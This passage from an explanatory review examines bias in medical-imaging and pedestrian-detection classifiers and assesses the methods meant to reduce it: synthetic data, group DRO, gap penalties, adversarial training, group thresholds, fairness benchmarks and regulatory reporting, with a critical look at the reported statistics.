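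(*t*/number of classes) × sum of squared differences between the estimates,

where *t* is the noise step. The paper describes this term as keeping the classes distinct. But the term is smallest when the estimates are the same, so minimising it would make images of rare classes more like those of common ones.

The next table gives the equal opportunity gap, which compares sensitivity across groups, for classifiers trained with different kinds of synthetic images. A smaller gap is better. The groups differ by skin tone for skin images, by sex for chest X-rays, and by age (under or over 75) for brain scans.

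| Training images | Skin | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No synthetic images | 7.56 | 0.61 | 1.68 |
| Stable Diffusion | 8.19 | 0.43 | 1.87 |
| Generator with 1/*N* resampling | 6.72 | 0.55 | 2.28 |
| Generator with 1/√*N* resampling | 7.29 | 0.37 | 1.88 |
| FairGen | 2.70 | 0.49 | 0.66 |

FairGen had the smallest gap for skin images and brain scans, but not for chest X-rays. Ordinary Stable Diffusion images widened the gap for skin images, so adding synthetic images can make a classifier less fair. In chest X-rays, FairGen raised men's AUC from 0.71 to 0.74. Women's AUC was 0.76 without FairGen, so if it stayed the same with FairGen, the gap between the sexes shrank from 0.05 to 0.02.

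The paper's headline fairness improvements of 95.9% for skin, 80.0% for chest X-rays and 35.2% for MRI match the average relative change in four fairness measures, not the share of the gaps that FairGen removed. For skin, one measure rose by 203%, which contributes more than half of the 95.9%. For MRI, two supposedly different fairness measures differ by exactly 1.00 in six of the seven rows of the full table, so they may not be independent evidence.

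The training sets were small. The brain scans came from 150 people, and dark skin appeared in 10.6% of 2,150 skin images, or about 230 images across five diseases. An expert compared pairs of real and synthetic images for signs of disease and preferred the synthetic one in 17 of 20 skin pairs, 11 of 20 chest pairs and 5 of 20 brain pairs. FairGen also gives groups with low accuracy extra weight when training the classifier, so the synthetic images may not account for all of the improvement.

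### Copied patients and invented signs

A generator trained on few real cases may reproduce them almost exactly. *A Novel Metric for Detecting Memorization in Generative Models* (2025) found that diffusion models leaked 59% of a small set of blood vessel scans and 33% of a larger set of knee scans. *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models* (2026), which covered several types of scan, found copies of over 37% of patients, and nearly 70% of the generated images were copies.

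Adding such copies to a training set is much like repeating the original images. A generator could turn images of 20 patients into 2,000 synthetic ones without adding any variety, and the classifier could memorise them. Copies can also reveal a patient's identity. Checking that generated images look realistic won't detect copies, because they look realistic too.

A generator can also produce false features for groups that are rare in its training data. Suppose its only training images of Lyme disease show red rings on light skin. When prompted for an image of the disease on dark skin, it may darken the skin and leave the ring bright red. A classifier trained on such images would learn a sign that most dark-skinned patients don't have, and could become more confident in its mistakes.

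*Towards Facilitated Fairness Assessment of AI-based Skin Lesion Classifiers* (2025) found that synthetic skin images were generally better for age groups with more real data. Many combinations of age, sex and skin type had no real images. *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) tries to generate images for such missing combinations by putting together what the generator has learned about each trait. This method can't reveal a sign of disease that appears only in the missing combination.

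Doctors can check synthetic images for missing or invented signs of disease. In Ktena and colleagues' study, dermatologists considered only half of 488 synthetic skin images good enough to diagnose. Their first diagnosis matched the intended disease 56% of the time, similar to the 54% that other dermatologists achieved on real images. The check covered common and high-risk diseases, not rare groups.

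Synthetic images can therefore make a group less rare in the training data and equalise disease rates across groups. They can also weaken a shortcut if the generator can produce images of the disease without it. They can't show how a disease looks in people absent from the generator's training data, and they don't correct the labels the generator was trained on.

### Simulated pedestrians

For street scenes, developers can use a simulator that places three-dimensional figures in a virtual city and labels them automatically. In *Generative Texture Diversification of 3D Pedestrians for Robust Autonomous Driving Perception*, Bhowmick, Özeren and colleagues (2026) put generated faces on simulated pedestrians and trained a YOLOv7 detector from scratch. The table gives the detector's average precision on real images from two driving datasets, KITTI and BDD100K.

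| Training images | KITTI | BDD100K |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 real | 88.0% | 67.3% |
| 6,000 real and 6,000 simulated | 91.7% | 70.0% |
| Half real, half simulated | 45.1% | 54.9% |

The last row uses 6,000 images in total for KITTI and 8,000 for BDD100K. Adding simulated images to the real ones helped, but replacing half of the real images with simulated ones sharply lowered precision. Each real image also helped more than a simulated one. Adding 2,000 real images to the BDD100K set raised precision by 1.4 points, about half the gain from adding 6,000 simulated ones.

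Simulated data made lidar detection worse. Average precision fell from 48.0% to about 45% on KITTI and from 34.4% to 27.5% on another dataset, A2D2. Bhowmick and colleagues attribute this to differences in the sensors and in the density of laser points. A car that uses both cameras and lidar may therefore need different training data for each.

These results don't show whether simulation helps detectors find children. About one in eight of the faces used to train the face generator belonged to a child under 10, but the system changes only the face, so giving an adult pedestrian a child's face doesn't make the pedestrian child-sized. Faces are also tiny at a distance. An adult who appears 57 pixels tall has a head about 8 pixels high.

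Adding people who appear small in the image may improve pedestrian detection more than adding new individuals. *Generation of Synthetic Images for Pedestrian Detection Using a Sequence of GANs* (2024) found that training only on generated images worked worse than training on real images for nearby pedestrians but slightly better for distant ones, probably because the generated set contained more distant people. A simulator could likewise place many children at distances where they appear small.

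Training on equal numbers of adults and children is not enough if the images don't show the children clearly. In the image-size tests in *Age Should Not Matter*, the miss rate for children was very high at the smallest size despite this balance.

Night scenes are hard to simulate because dark photographs have more noise relative to the signal. If a camera pixel collects 10,000 particles of light by day, the random variation is about 100, or 1% of the signal. If it collects 100 particles at night, the variation is about 10, or 10%. Darkening a daytime photograph leaves the noise at 1%, so a detector trained on such images may still fail on real night images. A realistic simulation has to add noise, glare from headlights and patches of deep shadow.

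Another way to get night images is to collect real video and label part of it automatically. If the detector misses a pedestrian in some frames, a tracker can follow the pedestrian from frame to frame and add the missing boxes, which can then be used to train the detector on its mistakes. But a pedestrian the detector misses in every frame never gets a box, so people have to label some of the video by hand.

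Simulators can also add people whom driving datasets leave out. *X-World* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) simulates pedestrians with wheelchairs, canes and other mobility aids, and *DiverSim* uses simulated people with different aids to look for bias in a detector. *CARLA Simulated Data for Rare Road Object Detection* (Bu, Zhang and colleagues) found that adding simulated images to a few real examples of a rare road object improved detection in real images. This suggests that simulation could help detectors find wheelchair users too, but confirming it would require measuring the miss rate for real wheelchair users.

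## Correcting the training method and the decision threshold

A developer who can't improve the data can still change what the network learns from it, or change the threshold a hospital uses to turn the network's scores into decisions. Some training methods give priority to the group with the highest loss, and others penalise differences between groups or hide group features from the network. Changing the threshold doesn't require retraining.

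### Training for the worst-served group

Ordinary training lowers the average loss over everyone. Worst-group training looks instead for the model with the lowest value of

max(A's average loss, B's average loss),

or the largest of all the groups' losses if there are more than two. In the table, group A makes up 90% of the data and group B 10%.

| | A's loss | B's loss | Average loss | Worst group's loss | Gap |
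|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.26 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Model 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Model 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.6 | 0 |

Model 1 has an average loss of 0.26 and model 2 has 0.32, so ordinary training selects model 1. Worst-group training selects model 2 because it cuts B's loss from 0.8 to 0.5 while raising A's by only 0.1.

The best-known version is group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation), which Sagawa and colleagues published in 2020. After each small batch of images, it updates every group's weight:

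new weight = old weight × e^(*η* × group's loss),

then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. The step size *η* controls how fast they change. If A and B start with equal weights, *η* is 1 and the losses stay at 0.2 and 0.8, B's weight rises to 65% after one update and 77% after two. If B's loss later falls below A's, the weight moves back towards A. Ordinary reweighting, by contrast, keeps the same weights throughout training.

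Group DRO requires a group label for every training image. It also weights groups by their training loss, which can be misleadingly low for a small group whose images the network has memorised.

Wrong labels cause the opposite problem. If a random 30% of a group's labels are wrong, no network can lower the usual loss for yes-or-no labels below about 0.61 on that group's new images. Group DRO may keep giving the group more weight, making the network worse for everyone else. This could happen with the chest X-rays that Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022) studied in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*. A radiologist on the team reread 1,200 MIMIC reports that software had labelled "no finding", and agreed with only 64% of the labels. Label accuracy didn't differ significantly by sex or ethnicity, but it was lowest for patients over 80, and the networks also performed much worse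 on older patients. Worst-group training by age could therefore concentrate on the patients with the least reliable labels.

A related method, Just Train Twice, needs no group records. It trains one network, then trains a second with extra weight on the images the first got wrong. Some of those images are mislabelled, so this method can also magnify label errors.

### Penalising the gap

A gap penalty adds the difference between groups to the training loss. Masroor, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Demographics*, give one version:

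total loss = average loss + *λ* × (highest group loss − lowest group loss),

where *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. With *λ* = 1, the three models in the table have total losses of 0.86, 0.52 and 0.60, so training prefers model 2. With *λ* = 2, the totals are 1.46, 0.72 and 0.60, and training prefers model 3, although model 2 is better for both groups.

Levelling down means closing a gap by making results worse for the better-served group without improving them for the other. Model 3 is even worse, because its results for both groups are worse than model 2's. The penalty doesn't prevent this because it depends only on the size of the gap.

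In *MEDFAIR*, Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022) argue that the right fairness goal depends on the decision. When a hospital allocates a limited number of intensive care beds, a bed given to one patient is unavailable to another, so keeping the gap between groups small matters. They suggest judging diagnostic models by the results for the worst-served group, because a better diagnosis for one patient takes nothing from anyone else.

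Zhang and colleagues trained networks to predict "no finding" in MIMIC X-rays, and penalised differences in scores between ethnic groups with increasing strength. The penalties compared sick patients with sick patients and healthy patients with healthy patients. One used the groups' average scores and another used the whole distribution of scores. With a large enough penalty weight *λ*, the gaps in sensitivity and specificity shrank to zero. But performance didn't improve for any group, since every rise in sensitivity came with a fall in specificity. AUC fell sharply and calibration got worse.

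### Hiding the group from the network

Networks can recognise traits such as race from an X-ray, so another approach is to train them to discard that information. In adversarial training, a second network, the adversary, tries to predict the patient's group from the first network's internal values. The first network learns to minimise

disease loss − *λ* × adversary's loss,

which rewards it for detecting disease and for making the adversary fail. If this works, the network can't lower a patient's score just because the patient belongs to a certain group.

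Removing group information from a network's internal values is difficult because signs of disease can also be clues to the group. Suppose two groups are the same size, and 20% of one and 5% of the other are ill. Four out of five sick patients then belong to the first group, so internal values that reveal the illness perfectly also reveal something about the group. To hide the group completely, the network has to lose some information about the illness. A milder version of the method hides the group only among patients with the same diagnosis, which avoids this particular conflict.

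*Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, by Jones and colleagues, proves a more general limit. It sets two conditions for success. The method is effective if it removes group information that ordinary training would have kept, and harmless if what remains predicts the label in the test data as well as the full image does. The proof has three steps:

1. Ordinary training keeps group information only if that information helps to predict the label. The method can therefore be effective only if group features add something to the signs of disease in the training data.
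2. Removing the information is harmless only if group features add nothing in the test data.
3. If the training and test data have the same distribution, these two requirements contradict each other.

The method can therefore meet both conditions only if the link between group and label weakens or disappears after training. In the MIMIC data, for example, "no finding" is more common among Black patients than White patients, so a network that can't recognise race will predict the recorded labels slightly less well. It could still perform better elsewhere if the difference in labels comes from missed diagnoses in Boston.

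The proof assumes an ideal network that ignores everything irrelevant to the label. Real networks keep some irrelevant information, and Glocker and colleagues could predict race even from the internal values of a network with random parameters. Removing information that the network never used might be harmless, but it wouldn't make the predictions fairer.

Jones and colleagues also did 660 training runs on chest X-rays, skin images and eye images, covering eleven combinations of dataset and trait. When the training and test images came from the same unaltered dataset, hiding the group either made no difference or lowered accuracy in both groups. Accuracy fell most where the group was hard to recognise, perhaps because the few clues to it were mixed up with signs of disease.

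They then damaged the training data for one group by dropping images, corrupting images or changing labels, and tested on undamaged data. Hiding the group helped only when the images were corrupted and the group was easy to recognise, raising accuracy for the group with damaged data and leaving it steady for the other. Hiding the group brought little benefit with dropped images or wrong labels, and it made results substantially worse for both groups where they were hard to recognise. Developers can rarely run such a test on real data, because it requires an unbiased dataset, and anyone who had one could train on it instead.

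### A separate threshold for each group

Group-specific thresholds change the score at which the network classifies an image as showing disease, without changing the network itself. The table adds a separate threshold for Black patients to the earlier MIMIC example, where a score above the threshold means "no finding".

| | White patients, threshold 0.34 | Black patients, threshold 0.34 | Black patients, threshold 0.44 |
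|---|---|---|---|
| Sick patients classified as healthy | 18% | 26% | 18% |
| Healthy patients classified as sick | 28% | 19% | 28% |
| Patients classified as healthy who are sick | 38% | 35% | 29% |

Raising the threshold for Black patients to 0.44 gives both groups the same error rates. It also causes more false alarms among healthy Black patients and makes a "no finding" result noticeably more reliable for Black patients than for White patients.

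Zhang and colleagues object that such thresholds no longer match clinical guidelines, which often recommend treatment above a certain level of risk. In this example, a White patient with a score of 0.40 is classified as healthy and a Black patient with the same score as sick, although each has a 40% chance of being healthy. They add that training methods that equalise error rates can have the same effect less visibly, by distorting the scores instead of moving the threshold.

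This objection holds only if the scores are calibrated in each group. If a network gives one group scores that are too low, the same threshold corresponds to a different risk in each group, and correcting the scores or the threshold makes treatment more consistent. ModelDerm may be such a case, since it ranked common skin lesions equally well on light and dark skin but gave lower scores on dark skin. Separate thresholds also make sense when the sign of disease differs between groups, as with heart size in children and adults.

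Using a separate threshold for each group also has practical limits. The hospital has to know each patient's group at the time of the test. A threshold set on a small group is unreliable. If a developer sets it to miss 20% of 50 sick patients, the true miss rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 31%. A pedestrian detector doesn't have a person's age before it detects them, so it would have to score children as a separate class to use a lower threshold for them.

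### Benchmarks against ordinary training

Researchers usually test a new method on a few datasets of their own choice, which makes methods hard to compare. In an early attempt at a fair comparison for chest X-rays, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested nine alternatives to ordinary training, including group DRO, Just Train Twice and adversarial training, on MIMIC and CheXpert. None did significantly better for the worst-served group than resampling the data to make every group the same size.

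*MEDFAIR* extended the comparison to ten datasets, including skin photographs, eye scans and brain scans. Zong and colleagues trained more than 7,000 networks with 11 methods. No method significantly beat ordinary training on overall AUC, the worst-served group's AUC or the gap between groups. This was also true on data from another hospital or type of scanner, where some methods that had ranked above ordinary training fell below it.

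A method called SWAD ranked first for both overall and worst-group AUC, though its lead was not statistically significant. It averages a network's parameters over many points in training and doesn't use group labels. Zong and colleagues suggest that it did well because real datasets have several faults at once and SWAD doesn't target just one. They tested for a consistent advantage across datasets, so a method that showed none could still be useful for the one problem it was designed for.

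The way the researchers chose among trained networks did make a significant difference. Developers normally train many versions with different settings and keep the one with the best overall result. Zong and colleagues instead kept only versions that no other version could beat for one group without doing worse for another, then chose the one with the best result for its worst-served group. In the earlier table, this rule discards model 3, because model 2 is better for both groups, and then picks model 2. The rule significantly improved worst-group AUC, with no significant loss in overall AUC. It adds almost no work, since the developer has already trained the networks.

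Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) published the latest benchmark in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*. They used over 10,000 hours of computing on seven datasets, two of them medical, and took unusual care to tune both ordinary training and the bias mitigation methods. The table gives the AUC of the worse-served group and the gap between groups, averaged over five runs. The groups differ by age in HAM10000 and by skin tone in Fitzpatrick 17k.

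| Method | HAM10000: worse group's AUC, gap | Fitzpatrick 17k: worse group's AUC, gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.847, 0.041 | 0.884, 0.029 |
| Group DRO | 0.840, 0.050 | 0.901, 0.019 |
| Gap penalty | 0.826, 0.031 | 0.885, 0.018 |
| Adversarial training | 0.817, 0.062 | 0.897, 0.029 |
| Random changes to training images | 0.847, 0.050 | 0.902, 0.025 |

On HAM10000, the gap penalty narrowed the gap between groups by a quarter, but only by lowering AUC for both, by about 0.02 for the worse-served group and 0.03 for the other. Group DRO helped on Fitzpatrick 17k but did slight harm on HAM10000, so a developer can't assume that a method that works on one dataset will work on another, even for the same kind of image.

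Tan and colleagues also counted how often each method improved results for both groups. The gap penalty never did, and in five of the seven datasets it left both groups worse off. Random changes to the training images, such as rotations and colour shifts, were the only technique that improved results for both groups in all seven. On HAM10000, however, almost all of the benefit went to the better-served group, so the gap widened. The choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes, also affected accuracy and gaps. Some published advantages of fairness methods may therefore come from comparing a carefully tuned method with a poorly tuned baseline.

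### Fair at one hospital, unfair at the next

*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a network that is fair at one hospital stays fair at others. The researchers trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC X-rays from Boston, covering four labels ("no finding", fluid around the lungs, collapsed lung and enlarged heart) and four ways of dividing patients (by age, race, sex, and sex and race together). They used six training methods, including ordinary training, resampling, group DRO and two kinds of adversarial training, each with 12 settings and three random starts.

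The researchers compared underdiagnosis rates for "no finding" and miss rates for the three diseases. On the Boston data, networks trained in the ordinary way had gaps of up to about 30 percentage points between age groups. Networks that encoded a trait more strongly tended to have larger gaps, with a correlation of 0.82 for age and "no finding". For enlarged hearts, ordinary training left a 20-point gap in miss rates between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Group DRO and adversarial training could close this gap with little change in AUC.

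This looks more encouraging than Zhang and colleagues' finding that equalising error rates made results worse for every group. The results may differ partly because a method can close a gap in miss rates by shifting one group's scores, which leaves that group's AUC unchanged. Such a shift would affect calibration, and for "no finding", networks with smaller gaps in error rates did have larger gaps in calibration error, with correlations from −0.45 to −0.85. They also had lower F1 scores.

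The team then tested the networks on X-rays from five other collections. Networks with a high AUC in Boston also had a high AUC elsewhere, but fairness transferred far less reliably. For each of 16 pairings of a label with a trait, the team compared the networks' fairness gaps in Boston with their gaps elsewhere. The correlation was 0.98 for fluid around the lungs paired with age. It was −0.50 for collapsed lung paired with the combination of sex and race, so networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Five of the 16 pairings had a negative correlation, and another three had only a weak positive one.

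Moving a classifier to a new hospital can open a gap in error rates by affecting one group more than another. A network trained at Stanford to predict "no finding" underdiagnosed women and men at nearly the same rate. On the Boston images, the underdiagnosis rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points.

A developer usually has no images from the hospitals that will buy the network, so the researchers looked for a way to choose a network using Boston data alone. They first discarded networks with a much lower AUC than the best ordinary one. They then tested eight selection rules on 42 combinations of outside dataset, label and trait. For each combination, they measured how much larger the chosen network's gap was than the smallest gap any network achieved.

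Choosing the network whose internal values revealed the least about the patient's group gave smaller gaps elsewhere, on average, than choosing the network with the smallest gap in Boston. This is likely because a small gap in Boston can result from several biases that happen to cancel out there, whereas a network that encodes little about the group has fewer ways to fail at a new hospital. Among the training methods, adversarial training transferred best.

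The advantage is less certain than the published p-value of about 10⁻⁹⁴ suggests. Comparing 42 results with 42 others cannot give a value that small, so the researchers probably counted random resamples as separate observations, as in the CheXzero study. The 42 combinations also share datasets and networks, and only one of the outside collections, CheXpert, records race. Trafton describes the advantage of adversarial training at new hospitals as slight in the MIT news article *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*.

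The result is also consistent with Jones and colleagues' proof. Their limit applies when training and test data match, and it concerns how well the network predicts the label. The 2024 study tested networks at hospitals other than the ones they were trained on, and ranked them by the size of the gap between groups, which can shrink even if neither group's results improve. Haoran Zhang, one of the study's lead authors, advises hospitals to test any outside model on their own patients, and to train their own if they have enough data.

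### Methods from 2026

New methods often produce impressive results on one measure and poor ones on another. Shoby, Palmer and Kurian (2026), in *Neuron Incidence Redistribution for Fairness in Medical Image Classification*, examined individual neurons in a network's next-to-last layer. In a network trained on skin lesions, the neurons that responded most strongly to disease also responded more to older men, whether or not the men were ill. This could raise older men's scores and lower younger women's.

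Their remedy makes the network spread its evidence over many neurons. For each neuron, they calculate its average activity, giving more weight to images that the network considers likely to show disease, and then train with

total loss = usual loss + 0.1 × variance of these averages across neurons.

The penalty is small when all neurons contribute about equally. Calculating it doesn't require any patient's age, sex or race. The table gives the gaps in percentage points before and after adding the penalty.

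| Images and trait | Sensitivity gap: before, after | False alarm gap: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| Skin, age | 10.8, 0.9 | 12.8, 12.3 |
| Skin, sex | 12.0, 0.7 | 7.2, 4.1 |
| Eye scans, age | 11.8, 9.4 | 12.7, 1.8 |
| Eye scans, sex | 7.2, 5.6 | 2.2, 4.8 |
| Eye scans, race | 3.4, 3.0 | 15.7, 10.7 |

On skin images, the method almost eliminated the age gap in sensitivity but barely changed the age gap in false alarms. On eye scans for glaucoma, the sex gap in false alarms more than doubled, and AUC fell from 0.847 to 0.817. The eye test set had about 160 healthy people of each sex, so the margin of error on a gap could be around 9 points. The increase and several of the smaller improvements may therefore be due to chance. Shoby and colleagues report gaps rather than each group's own rates, so readers can't tell whether a gap closed because one group's results improved or because the other's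 got worse. They also split the skin dataset by image rather than by patient, so the training and test sets may contain pictures of the same lesion.

*Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* (Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues, 2026) handles age, sex and race together. In each batch, the method finds the group whose sick patients have the lowest average score and the group whose healthy patients have the highest. It then adds a penalty if those sick patients don't score above the healthy ones. On MIMIC X-rays, this cut a measure of disparity from 0.254 to 0.127 and lowered AUC by only 0.007. Group DRO reduced the disparity to 0.163 and adversarial training to 0.154, with slightly larger losses in AUC.

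The measure is based on ratios:

disparity = 1 − ½ × (lowest sensitivity/highest sensitivity + lowest false alarm rate/highest false alarm rate).

The disparity measure can improve when results get worse. If two groups have the same sensitivity and their false alarm rates rise from 10% and 20% to 30% and 40%, the gap is still 10 points, but the disparity falls from 0.25 to 0.125. The study also used only patients with at least one of three conditions, so every false alarm occurred in someone who had at least one of the other two. Testing a classifier for hospital use would require healthy patients as well.

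Masroor and colleagues use subgroup discovery in training. They cluster similar images and apply existing fairness methods to those clusters instead of groups defined by recorded traits. With FairDi, the best of these methods, the average AUC gap between demographic groups fell from 0.082 to 0.067. With another, FaMI, it rose from 0.095 to 0.106.

Masroor and colleagues also prove that no demographic group can have a higher loss than the worst cluster if each group consists of whole clusters. Their skin data don't meet this condition, because every cluster contained both sexes, with men making up between 39% and 70% of the images in each. A network could therefore perform well on a cluster as a whole but poorly on the images of women in it.

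### Passing cases to clinicians

A network can pass a doctor the cases it is likely to get wrong, which could help a group on which it makes more mistakes. Zhang, Masroor and colleagues (2026), in *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human–AI Cooperation*, build such a system, called PecMan. They train a shared network and then a separate final layer for each group, such as men and women. For each image, another network, the gate, selects one or more of these layers, a clinician or a combination of both. The developer sets the minimum share of cases that the AI must handle.

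PecMan needs data on patients' traits during training but not afterwards. In a test on skin images where clinicians took half the cases, its gate sent about 30% of the remaining cases to the layer trained on the other sex. This did limited harm because each layer also worked adequately on the other sex.

The researchers tested PecMan on skin images, mammograms and two chest X-ray datasets. They averaged AUC over every possible division of work between AI and clinicians. PecMan scored 0.976 on skin images and 0.930 on MIMIC, one of the chest X-ray datasets, compared with 0.913 and 0.905 for ordinary training. It also scored highest on a version of AUC that penalises differences between groups.

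However, the researchers simulated the clinicians by changing a random 2% to 8% of the correct labels, depending on the dataset. On skin images, the simulated clinicians were right 98% of the time for both sexes. Real doctors make more mistakes on difficult images, and sometimes on the same groups as the network, as the Stanford dermatologists did on dark skin.

Suppose a network misses 20 of 100 cancers on light skin and 40 of 100 on dark skin, and passes half of those missed cases to a doctor. The last column uses the Stanford dermatologists' miss rates.

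| | Network alone | Doctor misses 5% in both groups | Doctor misses 16% on light skin, 60% on dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed on light skin | 20 | 10.5 | 11.6 |
| Cancers missed on dark skin | 40 | 21 | 32 |
| Gap | 20 | 10.5 | 20.4 |

Referral halves the gap if the doctor is equally reliable for both groups. With the Stanford miss rates, referral helps both groups but leaves the gap unchanged.

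Referral also depends on the system detecting which of its predictions are likely to be wrong. A network trained on biased labels can make high-confidence errors on the kinds of patients who were mislabelled, and a gate trained on the same labels gets no training signal to refer them. A trial with real doctors would need to measure the final miss rate in each group against independent labels, and how long referred patients wait for an answer.

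## What manufacturers report and regulators require

Most AI medical devices reach the US market through a process called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA then publishes a summary of the evidence. Of the 691 AI devices that the FDA authorised between 1995 and July 2023, 95.5% had summaries with no demographic information about the patients. In 13 of the 31 summaries that had some, racial or ethnic minorities made up less than a fifth of the participants. Only 60 of the 691 gave results for separate groups, including 49 by sex, 37 by age, 17 by race or ethnicity and one by skin tone.

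Reviews of narrower sets of products have found similar gaps. HMP Global Learning Network's *Limited Demographic Data Transparency Found in Evidence Supporting FDA-Authorized AI Devices* reports on a 2025 study of 24 devices for dementia, most of which measure brain structures on scans. For 12 of them, the researchers found no information about the training or test data in the FDA's summaries or journal articles. In Japan, none of the 20 radiology products in *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* came with results by age, sex or ethnicity. Three came with results by make of scanner, including a lung nodule detector that had a sensitivity of 65% on GE scanners and 69% on Canon ones.

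### Published tests of products on sale

Manufacturers and hospitals also publish tests in journals. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston et al., 2026) reviews 545 such studies, covering 252 radiology products. Of these studies, 392 reported how many patients belonged to each group by sex, age or race. Only 77 also reported the product's results for those groups, and only eight did so by race or ethnicity. The 77 studies cover 52 products, so the other 200 had no published result of this kind when the search ended in November 2024. Neither recent studies nor manufacturer-funded ones were significantly more likely than others to include group results.

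Walston and colleagues also calculate how badly a product could perform on one group without the overall figure revealing it. If a group makes up a share *x* of the patients,

lowest possible sensitivity in the group = 1 − (1 − overall sensitivity)/*x*.

This is the extreme case, in which every missed patient belongs to that group. Lunit Insight CXR, a chest X-ray product with more published studies than any other in the review, had an average sensitivity of 84%, and 47% of the patients were women. If it missed no men, the formula gives a sensitivity of 66% for women. The limit is much lower for small groups. If a product has an overall sensitivity of 90% and a group makes up 14% of the patients, its sensitivity in that group could be as low as 29%. Strictly, *x* should be the group's share of the sick patients, which may differ from its share of everyone tested. The result is only a lower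 limit, and nothing in the review suggests that Lunit's product performs this badly on women.

Accuracy alone can't show whether a device leaves patients better off, and few studies measure this. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) searched for trials of every AI device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They linked 34 devices to registered trials, and found only three that had been studied for their effect on outcomes such as death, serious illness or readmission to hospital. Nine of the 34 trials reported any results by group, three of them by race or ethnicity.

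Researchers who followed links in the FDA's summaries for 1,059 radiology devices found only three registered trials. The true number is probably higher, because this method could miss trials that began after a device was authorised.

### Missing evidence and evidence of harm

A product with no published results by group may work equally well for every group. The manufacturer may also have tested it by group and given the FDA results that the public summary leaves out. Abulibdeh and colleagues similarly argue that a lack of published evidence about outcomes doesn't prove that the FDA's oversight is poor, because the agency also monitors devices in ways that are not public. But a hospital that can't see results by group has to test the product on its own patients or buy it without knowing whether it works equally well across groups.

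Reports of faults don't fill this gap. For the 691 devices, the FDA had received 489 reports of adverse events, including 30 injuries and one death. Manufacturers had recalled 40 of the devices, some for reasons unrelated to classification, such as short battery life. One recall was for low sensitivity, which had delayed diagnoses. But these totals aren't broken down by patient group, and doctors are unlikely to report a missed disease they don't know about. A product could therefore miss twice as many cancers in Black women as in White women without prompting any reports.

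Direct evidence requires testing a product on patients whose diagnoses are known. Some tests have found large gaps. The Stanford study found one between dark and light skin for ModelDerm, though different mixes of cancer may explain part of it. Other tests have found no gap, including the one described earlier of a commercial skin cancer classifier on men and women.

### Breast screening products

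Breast screening provides some of the best data for such tests because services keep records on many women and follow them for years. In the UK, two readers examine each mammogram, and a third opinion usually settles disagreements. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested Google's software on mammograms from 115,973 women at five National Health Service (NHS) screening services. They counted any cancer found within 39 months, including those the original readers had missed. This avoids much of the problem with chest X-ray labels.

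The software detected 54% of these cancers and the first human reader 44%. Their specificity was similar, at 94% and 95%. Kelly and colleagues compared the two by age, ethnicity, breast density and the deprivation of the area where each woman lived, and found no notable disadvantage for any group.

For two small groups, the researchers could not rule out that the software was more than five percentage points less sensitive than the reader. One was women of mixed ethnicity, for whom its sensitivity was 4.8 points lower. If cancer was as common among these 1,132 women as in the whole study, about 20 had it, so the difference would amount to one cancer. The researchers also found that the software's scores were somewhat too high for Asian women and for women in their fifties, mostly at thresholds outside the range they used.

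Equipment caused a clearer problem. The software flagged 6.3% of women scanned on an older Hologic machine for more tests, but 10.9% of those scanned on a newer model. In 2023 the team ran the software at two London services without letting it affect patients' care. At first it flagged more than 11% of women at each, so the team had to change the threshold after about two weeks. The new images included only 73 cancers found at screening, too few to check whether the groups still had similar results after the change.

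In a larger study, *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results*, Oberije, Currie and colleagues (2025) tested software from the company DeepHealth on 306,839 UK mammograms. They simulated using it as the second reader. If the software agreed with the first reader, the first reader's decision stood, and if not, a second person read the images. The table shows cancers detected per 1,000 screens.

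| Group | Two human readers | With the software |
|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| 60 and over | 10.2 | 10.0 |
| Lower breast density | 7.6 | 7.5 |
| Higher breast density | 8.9 | 8.8 |
| White | 9.9 | 9.6 |
| Non-White | 8.0 | 7.9 |

Every group passed the test, which allowed the detection rate to fall by up to 5% of its original value. The share of recalled women who had cancer rose in every group. But because a person read the images whenever the software and the first reader disagreed, these results don't show how many cancers the software alone would miss in each group. Ethnicity data came from only one of the three centres, and the test combined Asian, Black and mixed-ethnicity women, which could hide a problem in one of these groups.

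Both studies compare software with human readers in the same group. Oberije and colleagues argue that equal results for all groups may be impossible, partly because dense tissue makes cancers harder to see. They argue that software should at least not make any group's care worse. This is a reasonable minimum for a screening service that already relies on human readers, but software that copied those readers' biases would also meet it. In the Stanford skin study, for example, a classifier could have matched the dermatologists while missing most cancers on dark skin.

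Employees of the companies that made the software co-wrote both studies, so neither was independent. A smaller study, *Performance of an Artificial Intelligence Support System on Screening Mammography Cases*, found no significant difference by age, race or breast density, but it included only 202 US patients, and its authors call for larger studies. *Screening mammography performance according to breast density* tested Lunit's software on 89,855 Korean women, but only 143 of them had cancer, an average of about 36 for each of the four categories of breast density.

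### FDA guidance

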